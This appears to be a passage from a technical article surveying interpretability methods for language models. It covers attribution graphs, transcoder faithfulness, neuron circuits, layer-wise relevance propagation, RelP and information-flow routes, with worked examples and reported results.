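The local replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original model on that prompt because the error terms make up any difference, so the match is not evidence that the features perform the same computation as the original neurons.

Step 4 makes the effects between features linear, so the only nonlinearities left are the features' own thresholds. The edge from a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$ is then

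$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\sum_{\ell_s\le\ell<\ell_t}\big(d_s^{\,\ell}\big)^{\top}J_{\ell}\;e_t$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of the source, $d_s^{\,\ell}$ is the vector it writes at layer $\ell$, and $e_t$ is the vector that the target uses to read the residual stream. The matrix $J_{\ell}$ adds up every route between them through the residual stream and the frozen heads. Routes through other features are not part of it, since these appear in the graph as separate edges.

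Suppose a "Texas" feature has an activation of 3, and each unit of activation adds 0.5 to the input of a "say Austin" feature, so the edge between them is 1.5. If the other edges into "say Austin" are 2 from "say a capital" and −0.5 from an error node, the total input is 3. This is also the feature's activation if it exceeds the threshold. Besides features and error nodes, the graph has nodes for the prompt's tokens and the output logits. Error nodes have no incoming edges, so when one supplies most of a feature's input, the graph can't trace that part of the input back any further.

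These edges are shares, like the numbers in a flow map, so a feature that is active on every prompt can still have a large edge. Ameisen and colleagues therefore treat the graph as a source of hypotheses, which they test by intervening.

Even a short prompt can give a graph with millions of edges. To prune it, they take the absolute value of every edge and scale the edges into each node so that they add up to 1. If $A$ is the resulting matrix, then

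$$B=A+A^2+A^3+\cdots=(I-A)^{-1}-I$$

gives the total influence of each node on every other node along paths of any length. For example, let "say Austin" supply 0.6 of the input to the logit for "Austin", and let "Texas" supply half of the input to "say Austin". The path through "say Austin" then contributes 0.3 to the influence of "Texas". If "Texas" also has a direct edge of 0.1 to the logit, its total influence is 0.4. The absolute values mean that a feature can rank highly by working against the answer.

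The default settings keep the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output, and then the edges that account for about 98% of the influence that remains. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one five-hundredth of the edges. The graph may still have hundreds of nodes, so the researchers group similar features by hand into "supernodes". For instance, when the model abbreviates "National Digital Analytics Group", three features respond to the word "digital" in different letter cases and contexts. The researchers group them because only the word's first letter matters here.

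To test a graph, the researchers return to the original model and change the features' contributions to its MLP outputs, often by flipping an activation from positive to negative. They hold the MLP outputs in a chosen range of layers at the altered values, let the later layers recompute, and keep the attention patterns fixed. If feature A feeds feature B directly, suppressing A is almost certain to lower B, because the edge already measures that linear effect. The researchers learn more from whether B's own targets and the model's answer also change.

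### Dallas, Texas, Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". It could do this in two steps, finding the state and then its capital, or it could have memorized a link between Dallas and Austin.

The graph contains both routes. "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, while features for the word "capital" activate a "say a capital" group that promotes the names of capitals. "Texas" and "say a capital" together activate "say Austin", which raises the logit for "Austin". Another path goes from "Dallas" to "say Austin" without the Texas step.

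Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but hardly affected "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing "capital" weakened "say a capital" and left "Texas" largely unchanged. Suppressing "say a capital" itself led the model to give answers that were not capitals.

A more demanding test used features from another prompt. The researchers replaced "Dallas" with "Oakland", found the "California" features that became active, and substituted them for the "Texas" features while the model processed the original prompt. The model answered "Sacramento". If it had relied only on a memorized link from Dallas to Austin, changing the state features should not have produced the capital of California. The swap is good evidence that the model uses the two-step route on this prompt, though it doesn't show how much the memorized link contributes.

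The method can also reveal steps that researchers did not expect. Lindsey and colleagues gave the model the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it added a line ending in "starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the second line began, although the researchers had expected the model to choose the rhyme at the last word. Changing these features altered the last word only when they were changed at the line break. The researchers found such planning features in about half of the poems they examined.

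Arithmetic shows how specific the features can be. For "36+59", Ameisen and colleagues found one path that estimates the rough size of the sum and another that computes its last digit. The second path includes features that are active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and that promote answers ending in 5. Suppressing the features for the final 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, as if the model had added 9 to 9. Suppressing those for the final 9 gave 91, although adding 6 to 6 would give a last digit of 2. The interventions confirm that the last digit has its own path, but the features' labels are not enough to predict every answer.

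These are the successful cases, and Lindsey and colleagues report that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even then, they understood only a small fraction of the mechanisms. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath describe later replications and extensions by researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind. But Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from trying to decompose models completely and toward work that could help AI safety within 18 months.

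### Why a head looked where it did

Freezing the attention patterns leaves out part of what the graph should explain. Ameisen and colleagues give the example "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which the model continues with "Sally". The graph has edges from the earlier "Sally" to the answer, but it cannot show that a head attended to "Sally" because the word before it was also "Aunt". Elhage and colleagues could already explain such heads, called induction heads, in 2021, and Ameisen and colleagues concede that their method might count as a step backward in this case.

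The same thing happens on a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended. The graph traces the answer "B" to the letter B in the list of options and omits how the model identified 1945 as the right year. The researchers later searched by hand and found three features that seem to mark the correct option, and interventions confirmed that these were crucial.

The arithmetic of attention offers a way to fill this gap. If we write the residual-stream vectors at positions $i$ and $j$ as sums of features, the head's query-key score splits into one term for each pair:

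$$x_iW_{QK}x_j^{\top}\approx\sum_{s,t}a_s\,b_t\;\big(d_sW_{QK}d_t^{\top}\big)$$

Here $a_s$ and $b_t$ are the activations of features $s$ and $t$ at the two positions, and $d_s$ and $d_t$ are their directions, written as row vectors. In the example, a large term might pair a feature for "the current word is Aunt" with one for "the previous word was Aunt". *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) explains attention patterns through such query-key attributions and adds them to the attribution graph.

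This answers the objection in principle, but it makes the graphs larger. With 100 active features at each position, there are 10,000 feature pairs for a single head and a single pair of words. Ameisen and colleagues also suspected that one computation may be spread across several heads, in which case the terms for any one head could be misleading.

Two methods from February 2026 look for simpler structure inside the query-key matrix. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) splits the space that queries and keys share into a few low-dimensional, interpretable parts. A head gives a high score when features in the query and the key line up within one of these parts. ACC++ uses the query-key matrix to identify the low-dimensional subspaces through which heads communicate, then uses these subspaces to trace the signals that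 caused a head to attend where it did.

Another option is to train a substitute for attention as well. An article in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread describes "multitoken transcoders", which take in the residual stream at every position and predict an attention layer's output. Each feature has its own attention pattern, a weighted mix of the original heads' patterns. This could help if several heads share a task, though it adds another trained approximation that researchers have to check.

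Attribution graphs also leave out features that are inactive on the prompt, even though an inactive feature can be the reason for an answer. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for known people suppress "can't answer" features. An explanation of why the model answers a question about Michael Jordan must include the fact that the "can't answer" features are off. Ameisen and colleagues found these features by comparing the prompt with one about an invented "Michael Batkin". Feature circuits therefore still need a contrast prompt for questions like this.

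### Whether the substitute computes the same thing

An attribution graph describes the local replacement model, which might reach the same output as the original model by a different method. Training the transcoder to match the output of every MLP block, instead of only the final output, should reduce this risk. Similarly, two sorting programs whose memory matches after every step are probably running the same algorithm. But another article in the Transformer Circuits Thread shows that a transcoder can still use a different method from the model it imitates. In its example, a one-layer model computes the absolute value of a number $x$ as $\operatorname{ReLU}(x)+\operatorname{ReLU}(-x)$. A transcoder with spare features could instead memorize the right output for a number that appears often in its training data, and its output for that number would still match the model's.

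*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) argues that the cross-layer design makes this worse. The researchers hand-built a two-layer network with four inputs, each either 1 or −1, to compute

$$(a\;\text{XOR}\;b)\;\text{AND}\;(c\;\text{XOR}\;d)$$

XOR is true if exactly one of its two inputs is true. The first layer applies XOR to each of the two pairs, and the second checks whether both results are true. The researchers then trained a cross-layer transcoder on all 16 possible inputs. With enough pressure toward sparsity, it reproduced both layers' outputs perfectly without using any features in the second layer. Its first-layer features worked as a lookup table, so the circuit went from input to final answer in one step. A separate transcoder for the second layer did learn to read the intermediate results.

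The training penalty favors the shortcut. For each feature, the penalty depends on the length of its output vectors concatenated into one. If a feature writes a vector of length 1 to each of four layers, the concatenated vector has length $\sqrt{4}=2$. If four features each write one vector of length 1, their lengths add up to 4. An early feature that supplies later layers directly therefore incurs a smaller penalty than a chain of features that follows the model's actual steps.

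Language models showed signs of the same problem. In a cross-layer transcoder for GPT-2 small, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while separate transcoders had similar numbers throughout. In Gemma 2 2B, nearly all the contributions in the cross-layer graphs came from the first two layers.

The two kinds of transcoder also gave conflicting explanations of how Gemma 2 2B recites the MIT license, a standard software license. After "sublicense, and/or", the model predicts "sell". The separate transcoders had features for lists of present-tense verbs, which worked together with features for words about selling. Suppressing the verb features changed the prediction to "selling" and had a similar effect on a made-up license. The cross-layer graph had no counterpart to these features and suggested pure memorization.

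The interventions show that the verb features can influence the prediction, so a graph without them probably omits a real part of the computation. But the researchers acknowledge that nobody knows the true circuit in Gemma, and the cross-layer graph could be right about this passage. They suggest penalizing a feature's output vector at each layer separately. One commenter who tried a version of this on a Qwen 3 model saw little change in how the active features were spread across layers.

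Ameisen and colleagues anticipated the general problem and tested the graphs against the original model. Across 20 prompts, the predicted influence of one feature on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of switching the first feature off. They also compared how the original model and the local replacement model responded to the same disturbance. One layer later, the changes pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (identical directions would give 1), but the differences grew over the following layers. This result supports short stretches of a graph more than long chains. In their case studies, they usually changed several features at once and chose the range of layers with the largest effect, which makes those studies a lenient test.

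### The return to neurons

Researchers could avoid both the error nodes and the risk of an unfaithful substitute by building circuits from the model's own neurons. Most had assumed that these circuits would be too large, partly because earlier comparisons used the coordinates of an MLP block's output vector, each of which mixes contributions from all the block's neurons. In January 2026, Arora and colleagues instead used the neurons' activations, measured just before the block combines them, and needed circuits only about a hundredth the size.

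Their test used subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, with sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars", which needs "have", not "has". With integrated gradients, neuron circuits were still somewhat larger than circuits of SAE features. The gap closed with RelP, a method that traces relevance backward. About 100 neurons were enough to control the choice of verb. A circuit of about 200 almost fully preserved the model's preference when average activations replaced all the other neurons, and replacing the circuit itself removed nearly all of that preference.

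They also repeated the study of cities, states and capitals on the instruction-tuned version of the model. Small groups of neurons handled individual steps, such as getting from a city to its state, and changing those neurons changed the answer. So the two-step explanation of "Austin" does not depend on a trained dictionary, at least for a similar task in a different model.

A small circuit is useful only if people can interpret its neurons. Cammarata argued in October that the early evidence that neurons are hard to interpret was misleading. The best-known example of superposition came from an image model in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. Cammarata, who discovered that circuit with Chris Olah in 2019, now says that no later neuron recovers the car feature from the combination. In a version of the model with a more modern architecture, 99% to 100% of the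 last layer's neurons were easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original. Cammarata thinks that most neurons that appear to detect several things came to do so by association. One language-model neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself".

The companion study by Tigges and colleagues tested whether descriptions of neurons predict what they do. AI agents wrote the descriptions, and another model used them to judge whether a neuron would fire in a passage. This model was right 95% of the time, but the comparison passages were random text, which is easier to rule out than a near miss. In a harder test, the researchers removed a neuron and used its description to simulate its strong activations. This repaired 73% of the damage that simulating those activations could repair.

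In November, Shone and Dunlap addressed two other reasons for avoiding neurons. The first was that the same direction might mean different things in different layers. They moved neurons' outputs from one layer to another and found that their meaning stayed roughly the same across most of the model. This weakens one argument for cross-layer transcoders, because researchers may be able to group neurons with similar outputs without training anything. The second reason was that models spread facts over many neurons. Shone and Dunlap confirmed that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but found that most of those neurons represent related concepts.

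In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, published the same day, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested neurons on practical tasks. Neurons steered a model's behavior about as well as trained methods. They detected harmful text better than keyword searches, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labeled examples.

Trained dictionaries are now optional for the MLP blocks, and a researcher who uses one needs to show what it adds. A dictionary may still give a simpler graph. Ameisen and colleagues found that both kinds of transcoder scored well above neurons on automated tests of interpretability, and that cross-layer transcoders gave the shortest paths. Arora and colleagues made their main comparison with SAE features rather than transcoders, so it does not overturn that result. inneratom-ai's counts suggest that neuron circuits could become harder to read as models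 grow.

The case for dictionaries is stronger for attention, because heads read from the residual stream, where neurons from many layers have added their outputs. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects models to compress features by superposition in the residual stream, but not in the MLP neurons. If that is right, researchers can read an MLP block neuron by neuron, but they still need a way to separate the features that determine where a head attends.

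## The case for tracing relevance backward

Every circuit described so far depended on someone's decision about what to leave out, such as where to set the threshold in ACDC or how much of an attribution graph to prune. The model's logit for "Mary" is a sum to which every head and neuron can contribute, and many of the contributions are small but not zero. Researchers who trace relevance backward therefore divide the whole score among its sources before leaving anything out. A reader can then ignore the small shares and still know how much they add up to.

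Researchers can also divide a score when patching is awkward. A patching experiment usually needs a contrast prompt, and Arora and colleagues point out in their work on neuron circuits that for many interesting behaviours researchers have no hypothesis from which to write one. Dividing a score also takes only one forward and one backward pass, however long the prompt is, whereas deleting the tokens one at a time takes a separate run for each.

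### Following the attention weights

Attention heads are the only components that move information between positions, so their weights are an obvious place to look for the sources of an output. In the upper layers, though, the weights are hard to interpret, because the vector at "Mary" by then also holds information from other words. A head that attends to that position is therefore not attending to the word alone. *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) proposed two ways of following attention down to the input tokens, called attention rollout and attention flow.

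Both methods start by averaging the heads of each layer into one table of weights $W$. They then correct for the residual stream. A position's new vector is its old vector plus whatever the heads brought in, so the old vector gets half of the weight:

$$A=0.5\,W+0.5\,I$$

Suppose a two-layer model reads two tokens. The first can attend only to itself, so its attention row is (1, 0) in both layers. The second token's row is (0.4, 0.6) in layer 1 and (0.8, 0.2) in layer 2. After the correction, the second token's rows are (0.2, 0.8) in layer 1 and (0.4, 0.6) in layer 2.

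Attention rollout treats each weight as the proportion of information that passes along a connection. It multiplies the weights along every path and adds up the paths, which amounts to multiplying the two tables:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0.4&0.6\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0.2&0.8\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0.52&0.48\end{pmatrix}$$

So 0.52 of the second token's final vector comes from the first token. Layer 2 contributes 0.4 of this, and layer 1 contributes $0.6\times0.2=0.12$. The remaining 0.48 comes from the second token itself.

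Attention flow treats attention weights as the capacities of pipes and finds the most that could pass between each input token and the final vector. A path can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe. From the first token, 0.4 can pass through its own position and 0.2 through the second position, for a total of 0.6. The maximum for the second token is also 0.6, because the pipe in layer 2 is narrower than the one in layer 1. The two figures add up to 1.2 because the algorithm finds each maximum separately, so attention flow can rank tokens but does not divide a total among them.

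Abnar and Zuidema trained a six-layer transformer to predict whether a missing verb should be singular or plural. They measured each word's importance by replacing it with a token for unknown words and checking how much the probability of the right answer changed. In the last layer, raw attention had a rank correlation of 0.29 with these measurements, while rollout reached 0.71 and flow 0.70. In layer 3 the figures were −0.11, 0.51 and 0.70. On a pretrained sentiment classifier, none of the three had a correlation above 0.14 with the input gradients. Abnar and Zuidema also warned that rollout and flow are biased toward the first tokens in models like GPT-2, where tokens can't attend to later ones.

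A larger problem is that attention weights show which words a head attends to but not what it copies from them. A head can put 90% of its attention on a word and copy almost nothing, because the value vector there is close to zero. GPT-2 small's negative name movers attend to "Mary" and lower its logit, yet rollout would count their attention as support for "Mary". Both methods also leave out the MLP blocks. Since neither starts from a particular output, they would give the same map for "Mary" as for "John".

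*AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) tested rollout on Llama 2 7B by replacing tokens with a neutral value, once starting from the most relevant and once from the least relevant. If a method ranks the tokens well, the model's confidence should fall quickly in the first case and slowly in the second. The score is the area between the two confidence curves. On Wikipedia text, a random ranking scored about zero and rollout scored −3.5, so the tokens rollout ranked highest mattered less than those it ranked lowest.

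### Dividing the score layer by layer

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the output instead. Researchers introduced it in 2015 to show which pixels an image classifier had relied on, and *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) adapted it to score the heads of a transformer. The method sets the relevance of a chosen output, such as a logit or a logit difference, equal to its value and then passes this relevance back one layer at a time.

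In a linear layer, unit $j$ receives $z_{ij}=x_iw_{ij}$ from each unit $i$ below it. These amounts and a bias $b_j$ add up to $z_j$. LRP then gives unit $i$

$$R_i=\sum_j\frac{z_{ij}}{z_j+\epsilon\,\operatorname{sign}(z_j)}\,R_j$$

An input that supplied a third of a unit's total gets a third of that unit's relevance. Suppose unit $j$ has a relevance of 4 and its two inputs contributed 3 and −1, for a total of 2. The inputs then get 6 and −2, which still add up to 4. The negative share goes to the input that lowered the total.

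If every layer hands down exactly what it received, the relevances in each layer have the same sum:

$$\sum_i R_i^{(0)}=\cdots=\sum_j R_j^{(l)}=\cdots=\text{logit}$$

This property, called conservation, gives every relevance a fixed scale. If the logit difference is 4, a neuron with a relevance of 0.5 accounts for an eighth of it. The total is conserved only if we count biases as sources, because a bias that supplied part of $z_j$ receives the same part of the relevance. The small number $\epsilon$ also absorbs a little relevance. We include it because contributions can nearly cancel. Without it, contributions of 10 and −9.9 would split a relevance of 1 into shares of 100 and −99.

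In a purely linear network, each input's relevance equals the amount the output would change if that input were set to zero, as You, Zeng and colleagues (2025) note in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*. The disputes about LRP come from the nonlinear steps, each of which needs its own rule.

| Step | Where the relevance goes | Held constant |
|---|---|---|
| Linear layer or sum | To each input, in proportion to what it supplied | Nothing |
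| Normalization | Straight through | The size of the vector that it divides by |
| Activation function | All of it to the function's one input | The ratio of output to input |
| Gate | Half to each of the two factors | Nothing |
| Attention | To the value vectors only | The attention weights |

The rules for normalization and attention come from *XAI for Transformers* (2022), which identified these two steps as the main reasons that gradient-based explanations of transformers are unreliable. Normalization divides the residual stream by its own size. Doubling the stream leaves the result unchanged, so the slope in that direction is almost zero, and a method that multiplies slopes by activations passes on hardly any relevance. Achtibat and colleagues calculate that with typical settings, an ordinary linear approximation would lose 99% of the relevance at this step. If the size is treated as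 a constant, normalization just multiplies by a fixed number, and all of the relevance is passed on. They also derived this rule from a Taylor expansion around zero rather than around the actual activations, so it is justified by more than convenience.

Gates cause the opposite error. Many current MLP blocks compute two numbers from the same stream and multiply them. If the numbers are 3 and 4, the product is 12, but multiplying each number by its slope assigns 12 to each, or 24 in total. Arora and colleagues proved that without a correction, every gated block doubles the attribution of a path through it, so ten such blocks would multiply it by 1,024. The half rule halves each factor's share, so in the example each factor gets 6 and the total is 12.

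If we hold the attention weights constant, a head's output is a weighted sum of value vectors, and each position gets relevance in proportion to what the head copied from it. This corrects rollout's main mistakes. A word with a tiny value vector gets almost no relevance, and a negative name mover gives "Mary" negative relevance.

Researchers do not need to program all of this layer by layer. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) collects the proofs that ordinary backpropagation gives the same answer if the software treats the constants in the table as fixed numbers and multiplies each resulting slope by its activation. The model's output does not change. In timings on two models, this method ran 1.5 to 2 times as fast as software that applies the rules explicitly. Attribution graphs hold the same quantities constant.

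### Carrying relevance into the attention weights

Constant attention weights leave the same gap here as in attribution graphs, which cannot show why a head looked where it did. On the names task, no relevance could reach the S-inhibition heads through the queries of the name movers. AttnLRP, the method of Achtibat and colleagues, also sends relevance through the weights to the queries and keys:

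1. A head's output is a sum of products, each an attention weight times a value. AttnLRP divides the relevance among the products and then gives half of each share to the weight and half to the value.
2. It passes the weights' relevance back through the softmax to the raw attention scores.
3. Each raw score is itself a product of a query and a key, so both get half.

If $v_{jp}$ is coordinate $p$ of the value vector at position $j$ and $o_{ip}$ is the same coordinate of the head's output at position $i$, the weight's share in step 1 is

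$$R_{a_{ij}}=\sum_p\frac{a_{ij}\,v_{jp}}{2\,o_{ip}}\,R_{o_{ip}}$$

leaving out $\epsilon$. For step 2, let $s_{ij}$ be the raw score behind the weight $a_{ij}$. Its relevance is

$$R_{s_{ij}}=s_{ij}\Big(R_{a_{ij}}-a_{ij}\sum_k R_{a_{ik}}\Big)$$

A softmax turns raw scores of 2 and 0 at two positions into weights of 0.88 and 0.12. If the first weight has a relevance of 1 and the second has none, the first score receives $2\times(1-0.88)=0.24$ and the second receives nothing. The remaining 0.76 reaches neither score. Achtibat and colleagues assign it to a built-in bias, because a softmax would give each position a weight of 0.5 even if both scores were zero. That is reasonable, but relevance is then conserved at this step only if the bias's share is counted. Arras and colleagues say that the rule does not conserve the total between the softmax's outputs and inputs.

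On the Wikipedia test, AttnLRP scored 10.9, the version with constant attention weights scored 7.9, and integrated gradients scored 4.1. This test is imperfect, since a prompt with half its tokens blanked out is unlike anything the model has seen. Achtibat and colleagues also checked how often the most relevant token was part of the correct answer to a question about a passage. For Flan-T5-XL, the rates were close, at 94% for AttnLRP and 91% with constant weights. For Mixtral 8x7B, they were 96% and 50%. Achtibat and colleagues attribute the larger gap to Mixtral's additional gates and to a softmax outside its attention heads, so the gap is weak evidence about whether heads need the extra rules.

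Relevance can also be assigned to single neurons, which researchers can then test directly. For the prompt "The ice bear lives in the", the small language model Phi-1.5 predicts "Arctic". AttnLRP identified neuron 3948 in layer 17, which activates on text about cold weather and promotes words such as "freezing" and "Arctic". For a prompt about children who love sugar, it identified a neuron in layer 18 that promotes words about sweets. When the researchers switched off the first neuron and strongly amplified the second, the model wrote that ice bears live in the "sweet, sugary treats of the candy store". Amplifying a neuron associated with dryness and sand produced "desert". These are selected examples, but the relevance scores did lead researchers to neurons that control the answer.

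### Using relevance to find circuits

Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, changed one term in attribution patching, the gradient-based estimate of a patching effect. LRP writes the relevance of each activation as the activation times a coefficient $\rho$, and relevance patching, or RelP, uses that coefficient in place of the gradient:

$$\hat c(n)=\big(n(x')-n(x)\big)^{\top}\rho_n$$

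Here $n(x)$ is a component's activation on the original prompt and $n(x')$ is its activation on the contrast prompt. The computation still takes two forward passes and one backward pass.

Normalization shows why this can help. Suppose the stream holds two numbers, 3 and 1. Normalization divides each by their root mean square, $\sqrt{5}\approx2.24$, so the 3 becomes $3/2.24=1.34$. Patching the 3 to 0 lowers the result to 0, so the true effect is −1.34. Attribution patching multiplies the change of −3 by the gradient, which is only 0.045 because raising the number also raises the divisor. Its estimate is therefore −0.13. RelP holds the divisor at 2.24 and gets −1.34, which matches the true effect. RelP is not always this accurate. If patching moves the number from 3 to 1 instead, the true effect is −0.34, but RelP estimates −0.89 and attribution patching estimates −0.09.

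Jafari and colleagues tested both methods on the names task with 100 pairs of prompts, in which the contrast prompt swapped the roles of the two names. They also ran true activation patching on eight models and measured how closely each method's estimates correlated with its results. The table shows the correlations for four of the models, with attribution patching first and RelP second.

| Model | MLP outputs | Attention outputs | Residual stream |
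|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.195 / 0.992 | 0.979 / 0.962 | 0.753 / 0.968 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.006 / 0.956 | 0.461 / 0.965 | 0.740 / 0.853 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.910 / 0.952 | 0.942 / 0.956 | 0.391 / 0.769 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.471 / 0.622 | 0.395 / 0.569 | 0.230 / 0.549 |

RelP did better than attribution patching in 23 of the 24 comparisons across all eight models, the exception being attention outputs in GPT-2 small. The most striking result was for the MLP outputs of GPT-2 large, where attribution patching was no better than guessing and RelP came close to the true effects. But the advantage was small wherever attribution patching already worked, as with most attention outputs. The correlations were weakest for Qwen2 7B, the largest model tested, so the near-perfect correlations on GPT-2 may not carry over to models of the size people use. Correlation also doesn't measure whether the estimates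 are the right size, so RelP's estimates could all be twice as large as the true effects and still correlate perfectly with them.

In these experiments, Jafari and colleagues let ordinary gradients pass through attention without a special rule. Their version of RelP therefore does not conserve relevance, so its numbers are not strictly shares of the logit difference. Using ordinary gradients may well suit the names task, which depends heavily on queries and keys. The version that Arora and colleagues developed at the same time holds attention weights constant and conserves relevance.

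Both groups compared RelP with integrated gradients on subject-verb agreement. Jafari and colleagues looked for circuits of SAE features in Pythia-70M, using 300 prompts to find the circuits and 100 others to evaluate them. RelP's circuits were about as faithful as those from integrated gradients with ten steps, and finding them took roughly a tenth as many backward passes. They were somewhat more faithful when the circuits consisted of neurons, or of features without the error nodes for attention and MLP blocks. About 100 features accounted for most of the model's performance, while it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half. Arora and colleagues needed only about 200 neurons for nearly all of the behaviour in Llama 3.1 8B, but the models differ, and the two groups may have defined neurons differently.

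Arora and colleagues found RelP better than integrated gradients in almost all of their settings, though it did not help with SAE features of the residual stream. They also ran it without contrast prompts by setting the second activation to zero. The formula then reduces, apart from its sign, to an activation times its coefficient, which is plain relevance. This version still needed fewer neurons than integrated gradients to produce a good circuit. That is good evidence for tracing relevance backward, because dividing the score without reference to an alternative prompt picked out neurons that passed a test by intervention.

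Conservation was also useful in their study of state capitals. For the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, they kept every neuron whose relevance was at least 0.5% of the combined score of the model's five most likely next tokens. Such a cutoff is meaningful only if relevance is a share of the output. It left 257 neurons, from which the researchers chose 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Strengthening or weakening a group changed the model's answer in five of six cases. Changing the "state" group left the top answer the same, even though the group had relevance.

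### Who chooses the rules

Nothing in a transformer requires a product's relevance to be split in half. You et al. show how much can depend on such a choice with the function $x_1x_2x_3$ and the inputs 2, 3 and 4, which give an output of 24. If the network first multiplies $x_1$ by $x_2$, the half rule assigns the inputs relevances of 6, 6 and 12. If it first multiplies $x_2$ by $x_3$, the relevances are 12, 6 and 6. Achtibat et al. also have a rule for multiplying any number of factors in one step, which would assign 8 to each input. Yet setting any one of the inputs to zero reduces the output by the full 24.

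The same thing happened in a small network that You and colleagues trained to recognize handwritten digits. Its attention had no softmax, so multiplying the query, key and value matrices in either order gave the same output. AttnLRP's results for the two orders had a correlation of only 0.79. Integrated gradients depends only on the function a network computes, so it gave identical results for both orders, but its scores had a correlation of −0.37 with the effect of removing each pixel. A method can evidently have this property and still explain a network poorly.

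People who use LRP can answer that an explanation of a mechanism *should* depend on the steps, since two programs can reach the same output in different ways. The softmax in a standard transformer also sits between the two products and fixes their order. This answers part of the objection, but leaves open why the two factors should get equal shares and whether the weights should get any relevance.

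The evidence on that last question is mixed. You et al. compared the two treatments of attention on BERT, an older model, by deleting one token at a time. On short film reviews, the scores with constant attention weights correlated with the effects of deletion at 0.52, compared with 0.22 for AttnLRP. On longer reviews, the correlations were nearly equal, at 0.26 and 0.25. They suspect that the softmax rule causes AttnLRP's weaker result, because it relies on slopes that can be misleading when several raw scores are large but similar. Switching off the rule helped most in the middle and later layers.

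Arras and colleagues tested attribution methods on about 29,000 natural sentences in which a model has to choose between a singular and a plural verb. They checked whether each method ranked the verb's subject, the known answer, among the two most relevant tokens. LRP with constant attention weights did so 74% of the time in GPT-2 small and 69% in Llama 3.2 1B, while AttnLRP scored 71% and 88%. ALTI-Logit, which does not trace relevance back through the MLP blocks, beat both on GPT-2 with 87%. The researchers could not explain why the best method depends on the model family, so for now a good score on one family is weak evidence that the same rules will work on another.

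The list of rules may also be incomplete. *Revisiting LRP* points out that earlier versions of LRP for transformers ignore positional encoding, which breaks conservation and loses the relevance of a word's place in the sentence.

Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, go further and argue that when different rules give different scores, nobody can say what a score means or which rule is better. They derive their method from the assumptions that components read from a sum and that both attention heads and MLP blocks select from a set of stored or computed values. On 300 sentences with GPT-2 small, its token rankings did better than AttnLRP's in a test much like the Wikipedia one, with an area of 0.085 against 0.066. But the assumptions alone do not determine the scores, because the method also divides a head's credit equally among its query, key and value, and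 limits how far cancelling contributions can inflate a share. Chen and colleagues report that their results are stable when they vary such settings, which is a more convincing defence of the method than the derivation.

The choice of rules is therefore a weakness if relevance is the final explanation, because the exact share assigned to a token or neuron may depend as much on the rule as on the model. It matters less if relevance is used to decide what to test. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) used RelP this way on Pythia models. The researchers used it to list a broad set of candidate neurons, compared the list with one from integrated gradients, and then intervened to find out which neurons had a causal role.

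## The case for mapping information flow in a single forward pass

In a single forward pass, a transformer computes every vector that its heads and MLP blocks add to the residual stream. *Information Flow Routes* (Ferrando and Voita, 2024) uses only these vectors to draw a graph of where the information behind a prediction came from. The method needs one run of the model and no contrast prompt, so researchers can apply it to any text. Relevance propagation, by comparison, needs a backward pass and a chosen rule for every nonlinear step.

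### Measuring what went into each vector

Each node in the graph is a token representation, the residual stream at one position just after a layer's attention heads or MLP block has written to it. The edges are the operations that connect these nodes. A node after an MLP block has two incoming edges, one for the block's output and one for the existing vector. A node after attention has one edge for the existing vector and one for each head's contribution from each position. As in an attribution graph, the attention weights and normalization factors stay at their observed values, so each head's contribution is linear in the vectors it reads.

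Every node $y$ is therefore a sum of incoming vectors $z_1+\cdots+z_m$. The importance of each vector depends on how close it is to the sum:

$$\text{importance}(z_j,y)=\frac{\text{proximity}(z_j,y)}{\sum_k \text{proximity}(z_k,y)},\qquad \text{proximity}(z_j,y)=\max\big(\lVert y\rVert_1-\lVert z_j-y\rVert_1,\;0\big)$$

Here $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's coordinates. Suppose a node is the sum of $(3,0)$ and $(1,1)$, which is $(4,1)$ and has length 5. The first vector is 2 away from the sum and the second is 3 away. Subtracting these distances from 5 gives proximities of 3 and 2, and dividing each proximity by their total gives importances of 0.6 and 0.4.

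If the second vector is $(-1,1)$ instead, the sum is $(2,1)$, with length 3. The distances are still 2 and 3, but the proximities are now 1 and 0, so the first vector gets an importance of 1 and the second gets 0. The second vector disappears from the graph even though it lowered the sum's first coordinate and supplied all of its second coordinate. Relevance propagation can assign a negative share to a component that opposes the result, but this formula cannot produce negative values.

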